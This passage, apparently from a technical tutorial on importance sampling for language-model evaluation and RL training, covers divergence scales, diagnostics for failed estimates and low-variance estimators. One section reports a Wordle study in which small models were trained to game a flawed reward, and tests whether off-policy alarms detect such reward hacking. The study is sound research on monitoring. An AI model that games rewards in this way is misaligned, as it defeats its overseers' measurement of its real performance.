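The log-weight of a response is a sum over its tokens, so by the chain rule KL(π‖μ) for whole responses is a sum over positions. Each term is the KL divergence between the two policies' next-token distributions, averaged over prefixes drawn from π. At a constant 0.01 nats per token, responses of 100, 500 and 2,000 tokens have KL divergences of 1, 5 and 20 nats.

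Chi-squared divergence multiplies instead of adding. If the next-token distributions have the same divergence χ²_token after every prefix, then for T tokens

1 + χ² = (1 + χ²_token)^T

Li and Liu (2025), in a blog post on reinforcement learning, give this exponential form for the variance of whole-response weights. Weighting each token separately avoids the exponential variance but introduces a bias.

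For long responses, the log-weight is often roughly normal because it is the sum of many small terms. Suppose it has variance s² under μ. The mean weight has to be 1, which forces the mean log-weight to be −s²/2. Under π the log-weight is also normal with variance s², but its mean is +s²/2. So KL(π‖μ) = s²/2 and 1 + χ² = exp(s²), and the effective fraction of the sample is

effective sample size / n = exp(−2 × KL)

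The following table applies this to a distance of 0.01 nats per token. The fourth column gives the number of samples from μ expected to include one of the highest-weighted responses that together hold a tenth of π's probability. A much smaller sample will probably include none of these responses.

| Tokens | KL(π‖μ) in nats | exp(KL) | Samples to reach the top tenth | Effective fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
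| 100 | 1 | 3 | 290 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 5 | 150 | 230,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2,000 | 20 | 5 × 10⁸ | 7 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

For sequences of 500 tokens, a million samples from μ have an effective sample size of about 45. For sequences of 2,000 tokens, no realistic number of samples is enough, even though the policies differ no more per token than they do in 100-token sequences.

An ordinary change of temperature can reduce precision this much. In the three-token vocabulary with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 gives a KL divergence of 0.035 nats. If every position were like this, a 200-token response would have a KL divergence of 7 nats and an effective fraction of about 1 in 220,000. The loss should be smaller in real text because many tokens are nearly certain at either temperature.

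A single average KL divergence can also be misleading when prompts differ. Suppose 90% of prompts have a KL divergence of 1 nat and the other 10% have 20 nats, perhaps because they call for long answers. The mean is 2.9 nats, and exp(2.9) is about 18. But the log-weights don't cluster around 2.9, so the theorem's condition fails. A few hundred samples might be enough for the short answers, but the long ones would need hundreds of millions. Until then, the estimate would reflect almost nothing of the target's behaviour on a tenth of the prompts. Calculating the KL divergence separately for short and long responses is better.

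### Distances between real models

The smallest distances are between copies of one model. When two BF16 engines run identical weights, the reported mean gap is 0.0122 nats per token. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, that corresponds to a KL divergence of about 0.12 nats over 1,000 tokens and an effective fraction of about 79%. A few extreme tokens would lower that fraction.

Compressing the weights adds much more divergence. In their study of training-inference mismatch, Li and colleagues found a gap of about 0.02 nats per token between a sampler in an 8-bit format (FP8) and a training engine at higher precision. Over long responses, the total was 8.9 nats. This is KL(μ‖π), since they averaged over the sampler's responses, but the two directions are equal if the log-weights are roughly normal. On that assumption, exp(KL) is about 7,300 and the effective fraction is about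 2 in 100 million. An 8-bit copy of a model can be a poor source of samples for reweighting to the original, even if its answers look much the same.

In the same study, a sampler kept its initial weights while the training engine continued to learn an arithmetic puzzle. With Qwen3-0.6B, the gap over a whole response grew by about 0.7 nats per training step, so it would reach 5 nats after about seven steps. How fast the gap grows depends on the learning rate and the task.

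The runs with Qwen3-1.7B also tested the normal approximation, using the effective sample size of individual token ratios. If the log-ratios were normal, this would fall below half the actual sample size at a KL of 0.35 nats per token. It fell below half at 0.15, at step 11 of training instead of step 14. Li and colleagues attribute this to a heavy tail, in which a few tokens have much larger ratios than a normal distribution would predict. The exp(−2 × KL) formula can therefore be too optimistic for real models.

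Estimation over whole responses can be infeasible even when the effective sample size for tokens is half the number of tokens sampled. At 0.15 nats per token, a 500-token response has a KL divergence of 75 nats, so importance sampling over whole responses would need roughly exp(75), or about 4 × 10³², samples.

Light fine-tuning can move the two policies a moderate distance apart when the texts are short. Amini and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on film reviews, and the resulting model's measured KL divergence from the original was 6.76 nats, so exp(KL) is about 860.

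*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) compares many more pairs. It uses each model's log-probabilities for 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large public collection, and reports KL divergence in bits per byte. The texts average 972 bytes, or around 240 tokens at four bytes per token. The last column converts the results to nats for a text of that length.

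| Pair of models | Bits per byte | Nats per 972-byte text |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in pretraining | 0.01 to 0.05 | 7 to 34 |
| Same training, different random seed | about 0.1 | 67 |
| Before and after fine-tuning (median) | 0.40 | 270 |
| Before and after 8-bit compression (median) | 0.44 | 300 |
| Before and after 4-bit compression (median) | 0.49 | 330 |
| Random pair of the same model type (median) | 0.95 | 640 |
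| Random pair across all model types (median) | 2.2 | 1,480 |

Taken at face value, these distances rule out reweighting whole responses from one model to estimate another for almost every pair. Reweighting between two models that differ only in their random seed would require about 10²⁹ samples.

These figures probably overstate the distances that matter for reweighting. Kishino and colleagues approximated the KL divergence as half the variance of the log-ratio across the fixed texts, which matches the s²/2 of the normal case, rather than sampling from the models. But the Pile contains many kinds of text, and if compression harms some kinds more than others, that difference adds to the variance. For 8-bit compression, the log-ratio has a standard deviation of about 24 nats per text, or 0.1 nats per token. Differences of that size between kinds of text would be enough to produce the 0.44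 bits per byte. Responses to a single prompt are more alike, so their log-ratios should vary less.

The FP8 measurement of 0.02 nats per token is only about 0.007 bits per byte, assuming four bytes per token. That is about 60 times less than the table's figure for 8-bit compression. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and compression methods were different, but the gap shows how uncertain this part of the scale is. For a particular pair of policies, it is safer to measure the log-ratios on their own responses.

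### Rare behaviours and the distance that matters

A large distance between whole policies doesn't prevent accurate estimates of every quantity. Let A be the set of responses that show some rare behaviour. Write π(A) for its rate under π, and π_A for π restricted to those responses and rescaled. For an estimate with a small relative error, Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the number of samples is about

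exp(KL(π_A‖μ))

again provided that the log-weights cluster, this time among the responses in A. The variance has a matching form. *Beyond exponential tilting* gives the squared relative error as χ²(π_A‖μ)/n.

The distance splits into two parts. If μ_A is the sampling policy restricted to A in the same way, then

KL(π_A‖μ) = log(1/μ(A)) + KL(π_A‖μ_A)

so the number of samples is about 1/μ(A) × exp(KL(π_A‖μ_A)). The factor 1/μ(A) is the number of samples from μ needed, on average, to see the behaviour once. The other factor measures how differently the two policies write such responses. Neither depends on how the policies write all their other responses.

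Suppose π gives dangerous instructions once in a million responses. The sampling policy μ gives them in 20% of its responses, in nearly the same words as π, so KL(π_A‖μ_A) is only 2 nats, where π_A and μ_A are the two policies restricted to dangerous responses. μ's harmless responses are in a completely different style from π's, so KL(π‖μ) is 50 nats. Estimating the mean of an arbitrary score under π would take about exp(50) ≈ 5 × 10²¹ samples from μ. Estimating π's rate of dangerous instructions would take about 5 × e² ≈ 37, compared with about a million if we sampled from π directly.

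This works only with the ordinary estimator, because the denominator of the self-normalised one brings back the 50 nats.

Sampling from a policy that is close to the target overall does not by itself reduce the number of samples needed. If μ is π, then KL(π‖μ) is zero, but KL(π_A‖μ) is log(1/π(A)), so the formula gives the usual 1/π(A) samples. A normal target with variance 1 and a normal sampling distribution with variance 1/2 are only 0.15 nats apart, but estimating the target's probability of a value above 2 takes about 550 samples with reweighting and about 44 with direct sampling. The narrower distribution produces such values only once in about 430 draws.

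Reweighting needs fewer samples than direct sampling when KL(π_A‖μ) is less than log(1/π(A)). For a behaviour that occurs once in a million responses, this limit is 13.8 nats. If μ produces the behaviour in half its responses, this accounts for 0.7 nats of the divergence, which leaves 13.1 for differences in wording. The following table divides the 13.1 nats by the length of the response.

| Rate under π | Allowance per token, 500 tokens | Allowance per token, 2,000 tokens |
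|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.012 nats | 0.003 nats |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.017 nats | 0.004 nats |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.026 nats | 0.007 nats |

If we compare variances instead, and the log-weights are normal, the allowances are half as large. At 0.02 nats per token, the FP8 copy would use most of the allowance for a 500-token behaviour that occurs once in a million responses, and would greatly exceed it at 2,000 tokens. Reweighting is therefore most promising for very rare behaviours that appear in short responses.

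The same formula applies to the earlier example with two harmful responses, where μ misbehaved 10% of the time but mostly with the response that π rarely gives. If μ had given the two responses in the same proportions as π, about 10 samples would have been enough to start giving useful estimates. With the mismatch, KL(π_A‖μ) is 6.1 nats, so the formula gives about 460 samples. Even this is too few, because the log-weights take two very different values instead of clustering around one.

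## Detecting a reweighted estimate that has failed

A reweighted estimate based on too few samples rarely looks wrong. It is usually too low and has a small standard error, because the sample is missing the responses that should dominate the estimate.

### Why the failure is silent

Suppose a team has 1,000 samples from μ, and the log-weights are normal under μ with a standard deviation of 6. Their mean must then be −18, and KL(π‖μ) is 18 nats. Reweighting needs roughly exp(KL) samples, which is about 66 million here.

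A typical response from π has a weight of about 66 million, but μ produces a weight that high about once in a billion draws. The largest weight among the team's 1,000 samples is typically about 3. The average weight has a true mean of 1, but its median is around 0.005. The standard error computed from these weights is about 0.004, while the true standard error is about 2 million. If π misbehaved in 10% of its responses, regardless of their weights, the ordinary estimate would usually be below 0.1%.

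These weights are very uneven, and several checks can detect that. Chatterjee and Diaconis construct a case that is harder to detect, in which μ samples uniformly from N outcomes, while π gives about half its probability to one of them and spreads the rest evenly over the others. Every other outcome then has a weight of about 1/2. If N is a billion, 1,000 samples will almost certainly all have that weight, so the variance of the sampled weights will be zero even though the samples miss the outcome with about half of π's probability.

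The average weight of 0.5 is low enough to reveal the problem, but it wouldn't be if the missing part were smaller. Suppose π writes 2% of its responses in a style that μ practically never uses, and those responses are always harmful while all others are harmless. The weights of the other responses average 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and none above 3. The estimated rate of harm is zero instead of 2%, and the average weight is only 1.3 standard errors below 1.

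### The computed variance as a test

A common practice is to keep sampling until the variance computed from the data falls below some tolerance:

computed variance = (w₁²f₁² + … + w_n²f_n²) / n² − (ordinary estimate)² / n

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a small computed variance can't be a valid test of convergence. For any tolerance ε, there is a sample size at which the computed variance is below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. This sample size is the same for every pair of policies and every score whose mean square under π is at most 1, even though the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate can be arbitrarily large.

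The theorem's bound on that sample size is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the result is conceptual. But the failure is easy to see in practice. The paper gives an example of 100-token texts, where μ writes "a" half the time and π writes it 70% of the time, and estimates the mean of a score that is always 1. The computed standard deviation stayed fairly small up to a million samples, which gave a misleading picture of the actual error. A small computed variance is therefore necessary for convergence but not sufficient. The paper does not prove that self-normalised versions fail in the same way, but says it is possible.

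They expect an estimate of the KL divergence to have similar problems as a test, because it would itself rely on importance sampling having worked. Their alternative is the share of the total weight held by the largest one:

largest share = max(w₁, …, w_n) / (w₁ + … + w_n)

One test averages the largest weight's share of the total weight over many repeated samples of size n, and accepts n if the average is below a cutoff such as 0.01. When n is below the exp(KL) threshold, larger weights are rarer but still add more to the total than smaller ones do, so the largest weight drawn is comparable to the sum of all the others. In a calculation about random paths on a 10 × 10 grid, the average share was above 0.2 with 1,000 samples, fairly small at around 10,000 and tiny at 100,000.

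Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that if the estimate converges, the largest sample's share of the total weight must become small on average, although their bound is too loose to use. They support the converse, that a small average share implies convergence, with a heuristic argument and a proof for certain models from physics. The converse isn't true in general, because in their example with N outcomes the largest share is only 1/n even when the estimate has failed.

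### Checks computed from the weights

The following table gives typical results for the two examples above, each with 1,000 samples.

| Check | Normal log-weights, standard deviation 6 | New style in 2% of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight | about 0.005 | 0.98 |
| Computed standard error of that average | about 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Largest share | about 60% | at most 0.3% |
| Effective sample size | about 2 | about 790 |
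| Pareto shape statistic | well above 1 | low |

The average weight is itself an importance-sampling estimate, and it is a useful check because we know its correct value is 1. Checking it also catches bookkeeping mistakes. *Rollout Correction* (Li, 2025) documents the checks in verl, a library for reinforcement learning on language models. The example code gives a warning if the average weight is below 0.5 or above 2, and Li recommends checking that the sampler's logprobs were recorded and passed on correctly.

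Checking that the weights average about 1 is impossible when they are known only up to a constant, as with targets defined by a reward. The check is also meaningless after normalisation. For example, verl can rescale each batch of weights to average 1, after which the check always passes. Some mistakes also pass the check, such as using logprobs from before a top-p cut for both policies.

Whether such checks detect a failure also depends on how the software computes the weights. Swift's *Training-Inference-Mismatch* describes similar checks in another training library, but its weight for a T-token response is the T-th root of the full weight. A 500-token response with a full weight of 22,000 therefore has a weight of 1.02. Checks on these weights are useful for monitoring training, but their results can look normal even when an estimate over whole responses is unusable.

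The effective sample size computed from the sampled weights with the earlier formula is never less than 1. In the example with normal log-weights, it is about 2, while the true value of n/(1 + χ²) is about 2 × 10⁻¹³. A low value is therefore a reliable warning, but it doesn't show how bad the problem is. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) points out that the formula relies on assumptions that rarely hold, and that a high value doesn't necessarily mean the method is working.

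The formula also ignores the score, so the same weighted samples can estimate one quantity well and another very badly, as *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) explains and the A/B/C example showed. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) repeats the criticism that checks based only on weights miss information in the score and in where the samples fall. For a rare behaviour, it helps to count the responses that show it and repeat the checks on their weights alone.

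### The Pareto shape statistic

The shape of the upper tail can indicate whether weights larger than those sampled are likely to exist. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015, *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*) estimate this shape by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights. From n sampled weights, they use the largest n/5 or 3√n, whichever is fewer, so they would use 95 out of 1,000. The fitted shape parameter is called k-hat. When k is positive, the chance that a weight exceeds a large value t falls roughly as t^(−1/k), so a higher k means a heavier tail.

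| k-hat | What Vehtari and colleagues found or derived |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Importance sampling is very stable |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | The variance is finite, but the error of the plain estimate grows considerably near 1/2 |
| 1/2 to 0.7 | The variance is infinite, but estimates are still useful if the largest weights are smoothed |
| 0.7 to 1 | Convergence is impractically slow and computed errors are unreliable |
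| 1 or more | The fitted tail has no finite mean, and the bias can be large |

A later version of the rule is stricter for small samples. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) gives the limit as the smaller of 0.7 and 1 − 1/log₁₀(n), where n is the number of samples, and credits this formula to a 2024 paper by Vehtari and colleagues. The limit is 0.5 for 100 samples, 0.67 for 1,000 and 0.7 above about 2,200.

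In the earlier example where two policies differ only in their chance of stopping, the variance is infinite but k is 0.53, so the statistic would correctly indicate a mild problem. With normal log-weights, the variance is finite but k-hat is well above 1, which is the right warning for 1,000 samples. True importance weights always have a finite mean, so a k-hat above 1 suggests that the sample hasn't yet reached the part of the distribution that contains most of the total weight.

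But k-hat extrapolates from the weights in the sample, so it can't detect a separate group of responses like the new style. Vehtari and colleagues also recommend a version specific to the quantity being estimated, f, which fits the tail of w × f, or of w × √(1 + f²) if f can be zero. For a misbehaviour score of 0 or 1, the second formula multiplies each weight by at most 1.41, so it adds little. Fitting the tail to the weights of the misbehaving responses alone is more informative if there are enough of them.

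### Checks with other samples

Responses from a second sampling policy allow an independent estimate of the same quantity. If the two estimates differ by much more than their standard errors, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence because both policies may miss the same responses. For example, two older versions of a model may both lack a behavior that the new version learned. In the example with normal log-weights, two such samplers would probably both give average weights close to zero.

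It helps to score the second policy's responses under the first policy, μ, as well as under π. If one of these responses has a far larger weight π/μ than any response in the first policy's sample, that sample has a gap. This check requires scoring access to μ.

A small on-policy sample is usually the best check. In the example with normal log-weights, a single response from π has a 99.7% chance of having a larger weight than any of the 1,000 from μ, so a handful of responses would expose the failure. The average of their log-weights also estimates KL(π‖μ). In the new-style example, 200 responses from π have a 98% chance of including at least one in the new style, and noticing it doesn't require logprobs.

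On-policy samples are less helpful for very rare behaviours. If 200 responses from π contain no misbehaviour, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1.5%, which can't confirm an estimate of one in a million. The weights of ordinary responses can't confirm it either, because its accuracy depends on how differently the two policies generate misbehaving responses. A team can still test its method on a milder, more common behaviour that it can measure both directly and by reweighting, but success there doesn't guarantee success with the rare one.

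### Off-policy alarms and reward hacking in Wordle

Since these checks detect that a policy has moved away from the logs, they might also help detect reward hacking, in which a model gains reward by unintended means. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a LessWrong post from August 2026, tested this idea on Wordle, a game in which the player has six guesses to find a hidden word. A green tile marks a correct letter in the right place, and a yellow tile marks one in the wrong place.

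The player was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model whose guesses were restricted to 156 words so that the exact probability of each one could be computed. The logs contained 2,000 games played by a policy trained to solve the puzzle, with 15% random exploration to meet the support condition. The flawed reward gave more credit for yellow tiles than for green ones. A policy counted as a hacker if, in actual play, it earned more of this reward than its starting model but did worse on a true score that was higher for quicker solutions.

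Seven attempts to train a hacker with reinforcement learning failed, so the author instead trained the hackers on examples from a scripted player that pursued the flawed reward. One hacker solved more puzzles than the logging policy (64.5% against 58%) but took longer and had a lower true score.

The alarm was set in advance to trigger when the effective sample size fell below 5% of the number of logged games. The table compares the self-normalised estimate of the flawed reward with the result of actual play for all eight target policies.

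| Target policy | Effective fraction | Estimate | Actual play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless variant of the logging policy | 0.64 | 0.397 | 0.385 to 0.401 |
| Trained on a flawed reward, not hacking | 0.48 | 0.396 | 0.382 |
| Worse player | 0.12 | 0.365 | 0.355 |
| Better player | 0.03 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Hacker, mild training | 0.00 | 0.321 | 0.443 |
| Hacker that solves more puzzles | 0.00 | 0.507 | 0.524 |
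| Hacker that rarely solves puzzles | 0.00 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| Former "hacker", certification retracted | 0.00 | 0.504 | 0.563 |

The alarm worked well as a check on the estimates. The three estimates that passed were all within about 0.015 of actual play. The other five had errors of up to 0.12, though two of them were almost exactly right, probably by luck.

The retracted policy also shows that an estimate can be badly wrong even when none of the weights looks extreme. Its largest weight was only 15, yet an unnormalised estimate of its reward was 0.11 instead of 0.56.

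The alarm failed as a sign of hacking, because all three hackers set it off, but so did the genuinely better player, and the worse player did not. The author then adjusted the temperature of the harmless variant until its weights had a similar variance to those of the puzzle-solving hacker. The effective sample size still separated the two policies perfectly across 20 subsets of the logs. However, a preset rule required each diagnostic to track the gap between flawed reward and true score clearly better than it tracked distance from the logging policy, and none of the six diagnostics did. This test was itself unreliable, because it estimated the hacker's gap with the same unreliable weights.

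A measure that looked more promising was the share of a policy's guesses that the logging policy would make almost only through random exploration. This share was at most 5% for the three harmless or better policies, 12% for the worse player and 15–16% for the hackers. But it was also 12% for the retracted policy, whose true score had not fallen.

Three hacking policies and three harmless or better ones are very weak evidence. If the alarm missed 63% of hacking policies, three chosen independently would still all set it off 5% of the time. The three hacking policies here weren't independent, since they shared a flawed reward, a starting model and a similar teacher. One false alarm among the three harmless or better policies is compatible with a true false-alarm rate from about 1% to 91%. The off-policy comparison also used a single random seed, so its results may not repeat. In the retracted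 case, the policy's true score first appeared to fall by 0.051, but two repeats gave changes of −0.002 and +0.002. The negative result is more secure, because one better policy that sets off the alarm is enough to refute the claim that only hacking policies do.

### What to report

Vehtari and colleagues recommend reporting the effective sample size and the computed error, with a warning if k-hat exceeds 0.7. For language models, a reader also needs to know which policies were involved and how many responses actually support the result. A useful report includes:

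- Both policies, with their model versions, system prompts and decoding settings, and whether the sampler's logprobs were recorded or recomputed.
- The estimator, including whether it uses whole-response weights, how it normalises them and whether it caps them.
- The number of prompts, the number of responses per prompt and the number of responses that show the behaviour.
- The estimate and its interval, together with the average weight before normalisation or capping, the largest share, the effective sample size and k-hat. For a rare behaviour, the report should repeat the last three for the responses that show it.
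- The size and results of any on-policy sample, including its log-weights if the sampler can score it.
- The thresholds chosen in advance and any estimates that the team discarded.

If a check fails, the result should be "no reliable estimate", even if the number looks plausible. A low estimated rate of misbehaviour with an effective sample size of 2 is not evidence that the target policy is safe.

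## Estimators with less variance, and their tests in reinforcement learning

When the weights are too uneven, a different estimator can sometimes give a usable estimate from the same samples. Most of these estimators accept some bias to reduce variance. Nearly all the tests on language models come from training, where data is unavoidably off-policy because the sampler lags behind the trainer.

### Capping large weights

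A truncated weight is the smaller of the importance weight and a chosen cap c:

truncated estimate = (min(w₁, c) × f₁ + … + min(w_n, c) × f_n) / n

If scores are never negative, this estimate is too low on average, because responses with weights above c count for less than they should. With a cap of 5 in the A/B/C example, each C counts five times instead of ten, so its estimated rate tends to 5% instead of 10%.

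The cap adds a bias of 5 percentage points but halves the standard error, from 9.9 to 5.0 points with 100 samples from μ. The typical error, which combines the two, is then 7.1 points, compared with 9.9 without the cap. More samples don't reduce the bias, so with 1,000 samples the typical error is 5.2 points with the cap and 3.1 without it. In this example, the cap reduces the typical error below about 300 samples and increases it above that. *Truncated Importance Sampling* (Ionides, 2008) therefore recommends a cap that grows with the square root of the sample size.

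For scores between 0 and 1 with true mean θ, the variance of the truncated estimate is at most cθ/n, however far apart the two policies are. The size of the missing part can be bounded too. The true weights average 1, so the shortfall of the average truncated weight from 1 is the share of π's probability that the estimate leaves out. With enough samples,

truncated estimate ≤ θ ≤ truncated estimate + (1 − average truncated weight)

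In the A/B/C example, the average truncated weight is 0.95, so the rate of C is between 5% and 10%. The range also covers responses that μ never produces. In the earlier example where π wrote 2% of its responses in a new and harmful style, the ordinary estimate was zero, but this range runs from zero to 2%. With normal log-weights of standard deviation 6, it runs from nearly 0 to over 99%, which fairly reflects how little we can learn from 1,000 such samples. Both ends still need an allowance for sampling error, and the method requires the exact ratio π/μ, not just the ratio up to a constant.

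Masking, a harsher alternative, sets any weight above the cap to zero. With a cap of 5, the estimated rate of C would be zero. Swift's documentation describes options for both truncation and masking, each for single tokens or whole responses.

### Weights for tokens, prefixes and whole responses

In reinforcement learning the quantity to estimate is a gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise its mean reward fastest. It is also a mean over responses from π:

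gradient = mean under π of Σ_t A × ∇ log π(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_t₋₁)

Here ∇ log π is the parameter change that makes token y_t more likely, and A, the advantage, is the response's reward minus the average reward for its prompt. Because the gradient is a sum over tokens, each token's term can have its own weight. The usual weight is the ratio for that token alone, r_t = π(y_t | …)/μ(y_t | …).

Weighting a token only by its own ratio corrects for the choice of that token but not for the prefix that led to it. Suppose the sampler begins a response with "Sure" 10% of the time and the target does so 50% of the time. After "Sure", the next token is harmful with probability 0.4 under the sampler and 0.8 under the target. After any other start, it is never harmful. The second token is therefore harmful 4% of the time under the sampler and 40% of the time under the target. Weighting by the second token's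 ratio, which is 2, gives an estimate of only 8%. Multiplying by the first token's ratio as well, which is 5, gives the correct 40%.

According to Li and Liu, the bias of token-level weights is on the order of T²Δ, where T is the length of the response and Δ is the largest total variation distance between the two next-token distributions. One factor of T comes from the prefixes, whose distributions can drift apart by up to Δ with every token, and the other comes from adding up T terms. The argument assumes that rewards and single-token gradients are bounded. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the same T² growth for a gradient without weights, so under this kind of bound, token-level weights don't change how the error grows with length.

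These bounds cover the worst case, and they guarantee very little for long responses. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that at 4,096 tokens, a classical bound of this type allows an error of up to 1,677 when the maximum reward is 1. It derives tighter bounds that grow as T^1.5 and as T, but these depend on the largest KL divergence at any single position, and limiting individual token ratios can't control that divergence.

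Whole-response weights have no bias, but their variance can grow as (1 + χ²)^T, where χ² is the largest chi-squared divergence after any prefix. Li and Liu consider the bias of token-level weights tolerable when the policies differ only through parameter updates, whose size the training algorithm can limit. For larger differences, such as those from mixture-of-experts models, they prefer truncated whole-response weights.

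A compromise that goes back to Precup and colleagues leaves out the ratios of tokens after position t when estimating a quantity that depends only on the first t tokens. Later tokens can't affect that quantity, so their ratios only add noise. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, apply this to language models by weighting each token's term by the product of the ratios up to that token. They prove that the gradient stays unbiased and that this prefix weight varies less than the whole-response weight. When the policies are close, the variance of the weight at token t in a response of T tokens falls by a factor of about T/t, which is 10 for token 100 of 1,000.

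The proof assumes an advantage that depends only on the tokens so far. But in the experiments, every token gets the same advantage, calculated from the reward for the finished response, which depends on later tokens that came from the sampler. So the version Zhang and colleagues tested, which also clips the weights, is biased. It still had the best average on their mathematics benchmarks with both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B.

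| Weight on the term for token t | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Token ratio r_t | Up to order T²Δ | Low |
| Prefix weight r₁ × … × r_t | None, if the term depends only on the first t tokens | Up to order (1 + χ²)^t |
| Whole-response weight w | None | Up to order (1 + χ²)^T |
| Truncated weight min(w, c) | From the part of the weights above c | At most in proportion to c |
| Geometric mean w^(1/T) | Remains with unlimited samples | Low |

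The geometric mean of a response's token ratios is close to 1 if the policies are similar. For 200-token responses with true weights of 0.0023 and 440, it is 0.97 and 1.03, so weighting by it barely changes the average. The geometric mean makes more sense as a filter. In the blog post *When Speed Kills Stability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) discard responses whose geometric mean is too far from 1, and report that the verl library and DeepSeek-V3.2 have adopted the method. A limit on the full weight would discard long responses more often than short ones, while a limit on the geometric mean applies to the average per token. Either filter changes the population of responses, so an average over the remaining ones no longer describes the target policy.

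### Outcome models and doubly robust estimates

Earlier, we saw that no estimator can do much better than the ordinary one in the worst case without extra information, such as a prediction of each response's score. An outcome model g(x, y) makes such a prediction, and could be a reward model or an automatic judge that imitates human raters.

The direct method draws responses from π, predicts their scores and averages the predictions. It uses no importance weights, so the variance is low, but any systematic error in g goes straight into the result. The doubly robust estimator, which Dudík, Langford and Li proposed in 2011, uses the logged responses to estimate that error and remove it:

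doubly robust estimate = mean of g under π + average over the log of w × (f − g)

Suppose the responses of kinds A, B and C have mean human ratings of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The true mean under π is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.62, and the mean under μ is 0.767. A good outcome model predicts the three ratings correctly, and a bad one predicts 0.7 for every response. The correct weights are 0.56, 4.44 and 10, and the wrong weights are all 1. With unlimited data, the estimates are as follows.

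| Outcome model | Weights | Direct method | Weights alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.62 | 0.767 | 0.62 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.70 | 0.767 | 0.767 |

If the model is right, the differences f − g average zero for each kind of response, so it doesn't matter how we weight them. If the weights are right, the second term equals the true mean minus the mean prediction, so adding the first term cancels the prediction and leaves the true mean. In general the bias is the mean under μ of (error in the weight) × (f − g), so it is small if either factor is small everywhere. When both are wrong, the correction can make the estimate worse, as in the last row.

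A good model also lowers the variance, because the weights multiply only the model's errors. If individual ratings vary around those means with a standard deviation of 0.2, then 1,000 logged responses give a standard error of 0.020 with weights alone. The doubly robust estimate with the right model lowers this to 0.011, provided that we sample enough from π to estimate the mean prediction precisely. With the bad model, the standard error rises slightly, to 0.021.

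But the correction, like other weighted averages, can fail without any visible sign. If the sample misses the large weights, the average of w × (f − g) is close to zero, and the doubly robust estimate is almost the same as the direct one. A small correction therefore supports the direct estimate only if the weights pass their checks.

For sequences, Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, apply the correction at every step. In the case of text with one score at the end, Q is the predicted final score after a prefix and its next token, and V is the average of Q over π's next-token distribution. Starting from the actual score at the end of the response and working backwards, the estimator computes

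D_t = V(prefix) + r_t × (D_t₊₁ − Q(prefix, y_t))

and D₁ is the estimate. Each ratio multiplies only the gap between the running estimate and the prediction, so good predictions stop the noise from building up. The price is a model that can predict the outcome of an unfinished response, plus enough access to π to average over possible next tokens.

*Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024), an early application to language models, examines whether people's feedback on one model's responses can be reused to evaluate another model. It proposes estimators with and without a learned model of the feedback.

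Outcome models are worth using when sampling from π takes little effort but scoring takes a lot. If a judge is accurate enough to be the final measure, the log is unnecessary. If people can rate even a few hundred responses from π, the same formula works with those ratings and weights of 1, which avoids the problem of uneven weights.

### Training with a sampler that falls behind

Li and colleagues' study of training-inference mismatch (October 2026) tests these corrections in the most detail. They use the extra score at the sampler's old weights, described earlier, to split the gap between each token's two logprobs into policy lag, which comes from the updates, and numerical discrepancy, which comes from rounding and compression.

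They trained Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, for 40 steps. Each step used eight responses of at most 377 tokens to each of 64 prompts, with a reward of 1 or −1. One sampler had up-to-date weights in an 8-bit format, so it had a numerical discrepancy but no lag. Another ran at normal precision but kept its initial weights for all 40 steps, so almost all of its discrepancy came from lag.

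The study compares several corrections, including importance sampling with token ratios capped at 2 and score centering (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026). When the samples come from π, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the mean gradient, because the ∇ log π terms average zero. They don't average zero when the samples come from μ, so even a constant reward pushes the model towards or away from the sampler. Score centering removes this push by subtracting the sampler's average of ∇ log π after each prefix.

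The study's own method, the discrepancy-lag correction (DLC), centres the numerical discrepancy and clips the ratio for the lag. It also copies the trainer's weights to the sampler whenever the effective sample size of the token ratios falls below half the number of tokens.

The table gives two results at step 40, averaged over three runs. The first is the KL divergence from a model trained on-policy, divided by the divergence between two independent on-policy runs, so 1 means no more than the usual variation between runs. The second is accuracy on 64 test puzzles.

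| Correction | 8-bit sampler, 0.6B | Stale sampler, 0.6B | Stale sampler, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7; 26.4% | 345; 0.2% | not run |
| Importance sampling | 0.7; 43.2% | 4.5; 20.9% | 115; 0.5% |
| Score centering | 0.8; 46.5% | 31.7; 12.2% | 7.6; 15.9% |
| Both | 1.1; 46.0% | 2.1; 32.0% | not run |
| Importance sampling, with weights copied | not run | not run | 2.6; 36.6% |
| DLC | not run | 1.9; 31.7% | 0.6; 51.9% |
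| On-policy training | 1; 46.5% | 1; 46.5% | 1; 57.6% |

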